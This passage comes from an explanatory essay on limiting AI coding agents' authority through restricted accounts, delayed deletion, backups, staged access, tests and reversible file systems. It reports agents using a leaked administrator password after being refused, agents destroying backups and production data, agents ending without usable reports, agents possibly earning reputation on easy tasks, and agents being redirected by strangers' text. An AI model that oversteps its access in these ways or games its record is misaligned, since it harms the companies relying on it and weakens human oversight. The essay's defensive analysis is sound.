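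The main drawbacks of restricting an account are the effort of finding out which permissions a task needs and the legitimate work the account then blocks. On ordinary tasks, the restricted accounts lowered the success rate by at most 9 percentage points, although this effect was impossible to judge on the databases where the models were already failing.

Restrictions also fail if an agent can find a stronger credential. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, nearly always after the database had rejected one of their requests.

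**Delayed deletion** keeps deleted data for a while so it can be recovered. The database ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, and Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. On ClickHouse, recovery reduced the number of trials with a loss from 68 to about 17. But the researchers tested recovery within seconds of the deletion, and someone who noticed after ten minutes would have been too late. The delay also did not cover rows that the agent deleted individually or tables that it emptied.

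A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that a customer may have asked the company to erase. But the delay needs to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake, and the agent's report will not always help people notice one. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had reached its turn limit. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the data before and after the agent's work instead of relying on the report.

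**Separate backups** can undo almost any change to data, even one noticed late, if the team keeps old copies long enough. They require storage and regular practice at restoring them, and a restored copy lacks any changes made after the backup. They fail when the agent can reach them. In more than half of the trials with a loss under the default accounts, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy stored in the same database as the original. Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, as GitLab's did. They also can't undo a password leak or an email to a customer.

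**Staged access** starts with tight limits and relaxes them as the agent builds a record. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with its user. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. After a user approves five changes to a minor file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. Users can also set fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to the production settings, that remain in force however many actions they approve.

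In a small test with invented approval histories, Hedwig and Claude Code each made 11 changes. For a cautious user, an AI judge labeled four of the changes as needing a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, which had the user's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive user, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. This approach therefore causes some extra interruptions.

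Its weakness is that it treats approvals as evidence of safety. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, so a system that learned from them would have asked for approval less often. Tomašev and colleagues, who also favour widening an agent's authority as its reputation grows, warn that an agent could earn a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A record of approvals is a reasonable basis for asking less often about routine edits, but a poor one for granting access to production systems.

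**Tests in place of review** limit how much faulty code reaches customers. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes Centaur, a processor design company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and most of the machines generated new tests at random. Luu says that fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. Because of that experience, Luu is comfortable releasing agents' code without human review.

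Luu estimates that Centaur spent about 55% of its effort on testing and could have put 2.2 times as much into development without it. Agents can now generate tests with much less effort, but Luu finds that the tests they write by default are poor. Even their random test generators, which often find real bugs within minutes, miss basic cases without direction. When agents make hundreds of changes a day, any behaviour the tests do not cover quickly gets worse.

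Luu's account of Centaur describes one company from memory, though Luu reports using the same methods successfully on many kinds of software since. A team that drops review because it has many agent-written tests has not copied Centaur. Tests of code also don't protect against a command that an agent runs directly on a live system.

### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into categories. An answer could fall into more than one:

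- 66% wanted agents to be more reliable, for example by checking their own work.
- 35% wanted them to be observable, so that developers can see what they do and why.
- 34% wanted them to be bounded by permissions and other safeguards.
- 19% wanted their actions to be reversible.

59% asked for at least one of the last three. One developer would be comfortable giving an agent much more autonomy if it could not easily cause a "large, silent failure". That condition is demanding, but it doesn't require the agent to make fewer errors than a person.

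Developers still asked for reliability most often and reversibility least often, even though recovery made the largest difference in the dollar example. They may think of the agent's skill before they think of their own backups. What they do also differs from what they ask for. About half of the 203 developers said they restrict their agents' access, but only 20% log or audit what the agents do.

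### Treating models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as they treat powerful employees. Security teams use the term "insider risk" for the harm that someone with legitimate access could do. Nadella says models can pose this risk without being malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that a better model does not automatically get more access.

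Nadella says the controls on what a model can reach must sit outside the model, where it cannot change them. He also wants a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, and says no model should be the only check on its own work. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, which he compares to an emergency brake.

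Most of this is ordinary security practice, and Microsoft sells software that provides some of it, but the proposal addresses the right problem. It does not require proof that a model errs less than a person. The brake is probably its weakest part. It could stop an agent that is slowly running up a cloud bill, but not a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, where narrower credentials or a delay on deletions would have helped.

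### Whether the limits cost too much

Many developers will object that these limits make an agent much less useful. An agent that cannot access production systems cannot restore a failed service at 3 a.m. The limits can also seem unfair, since an engineer who makes more mistakes than the agent may have had full access for years.

The objection about cost is partly right, and the dollar example helps weigh it. Without backups, the $200,000 errors account for $4.00 of the agent's average loss per action, or $4,000 a month at 1,000 actions. If these errors can only happen through production access, withholding it makes sense as long as the agent's work there is worth less than $4,000 a month. If backups repair 95% of the errors, the average loss from them falls to about $240 a month, and a ban is much harder to justify. Better recovery can therefore justify wider access, at least in a company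 that could survive the remaining losses.

Some limits also have few drawbacks. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo the changes. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that formats code, also destroyed or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it judged the changes acceptable, but the user could still reject them.

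On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. In this case, the limit let the agent do more work alone. However, the tasks were short, and a file system cannot reverse a deletion on another company's server.

As for fairness, well-run organisations limit people too. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives the example of a brilliant bank analyst who still does not get signing rights over the treasury account. Many smaller companies are much looser, but this is often a weakness in their controls on people. Amazon tightened the limits on its engineers after the S3 outage. A delay on deletions protects a company from its staff as well as its agents.

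A company also has reasons to limit an agent more tightly than a person who errs just as often. The agent acts faster, it may run in many copies at once, and text from a stranger can redirect it. For the failed service at 3 a.m., the company can make a fresh backup, then give the agent access to that one system for an hour. Someone still has to wake up and approve this, which is a burden, but usually a small one compared with losing the database.

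### When "it errs less than I do" is enough

Edits to files under version control often meet all of the conditions below, and so does work on a test database that is truly separate from production. Deleting production data rarely does. For a given class of action, a lower error rate is a good enough reason to let the agent act when:

- The comparison is with whoever would otherwise do this work, including their usual reviews, tests and backups.
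- Someone has measured both error rates over the same unit of work, with the current model, product and level of access.
- After any recovery, the agent's average error costs no more than the person's.
- The people who would bear the worst possible error can afford it and have accepted the risk. This includes errors that the agent could make with any credentials it might find.
- Any recovery the team relies on uses copies that the agent cannot reach, and someone has recently practised it. The copies last longer than it would take to notice the mistake.
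- The agent does about as much work as the person would have, or the extra work is worth the extra errors.
- The team could cope if all of its agents made the same mistake on the same day.
- Strangers cannot put instructions in front of the agent, or the agent can do little harm if it follows them.
- Safety does not depend on someone reading every permission prompt carefully.
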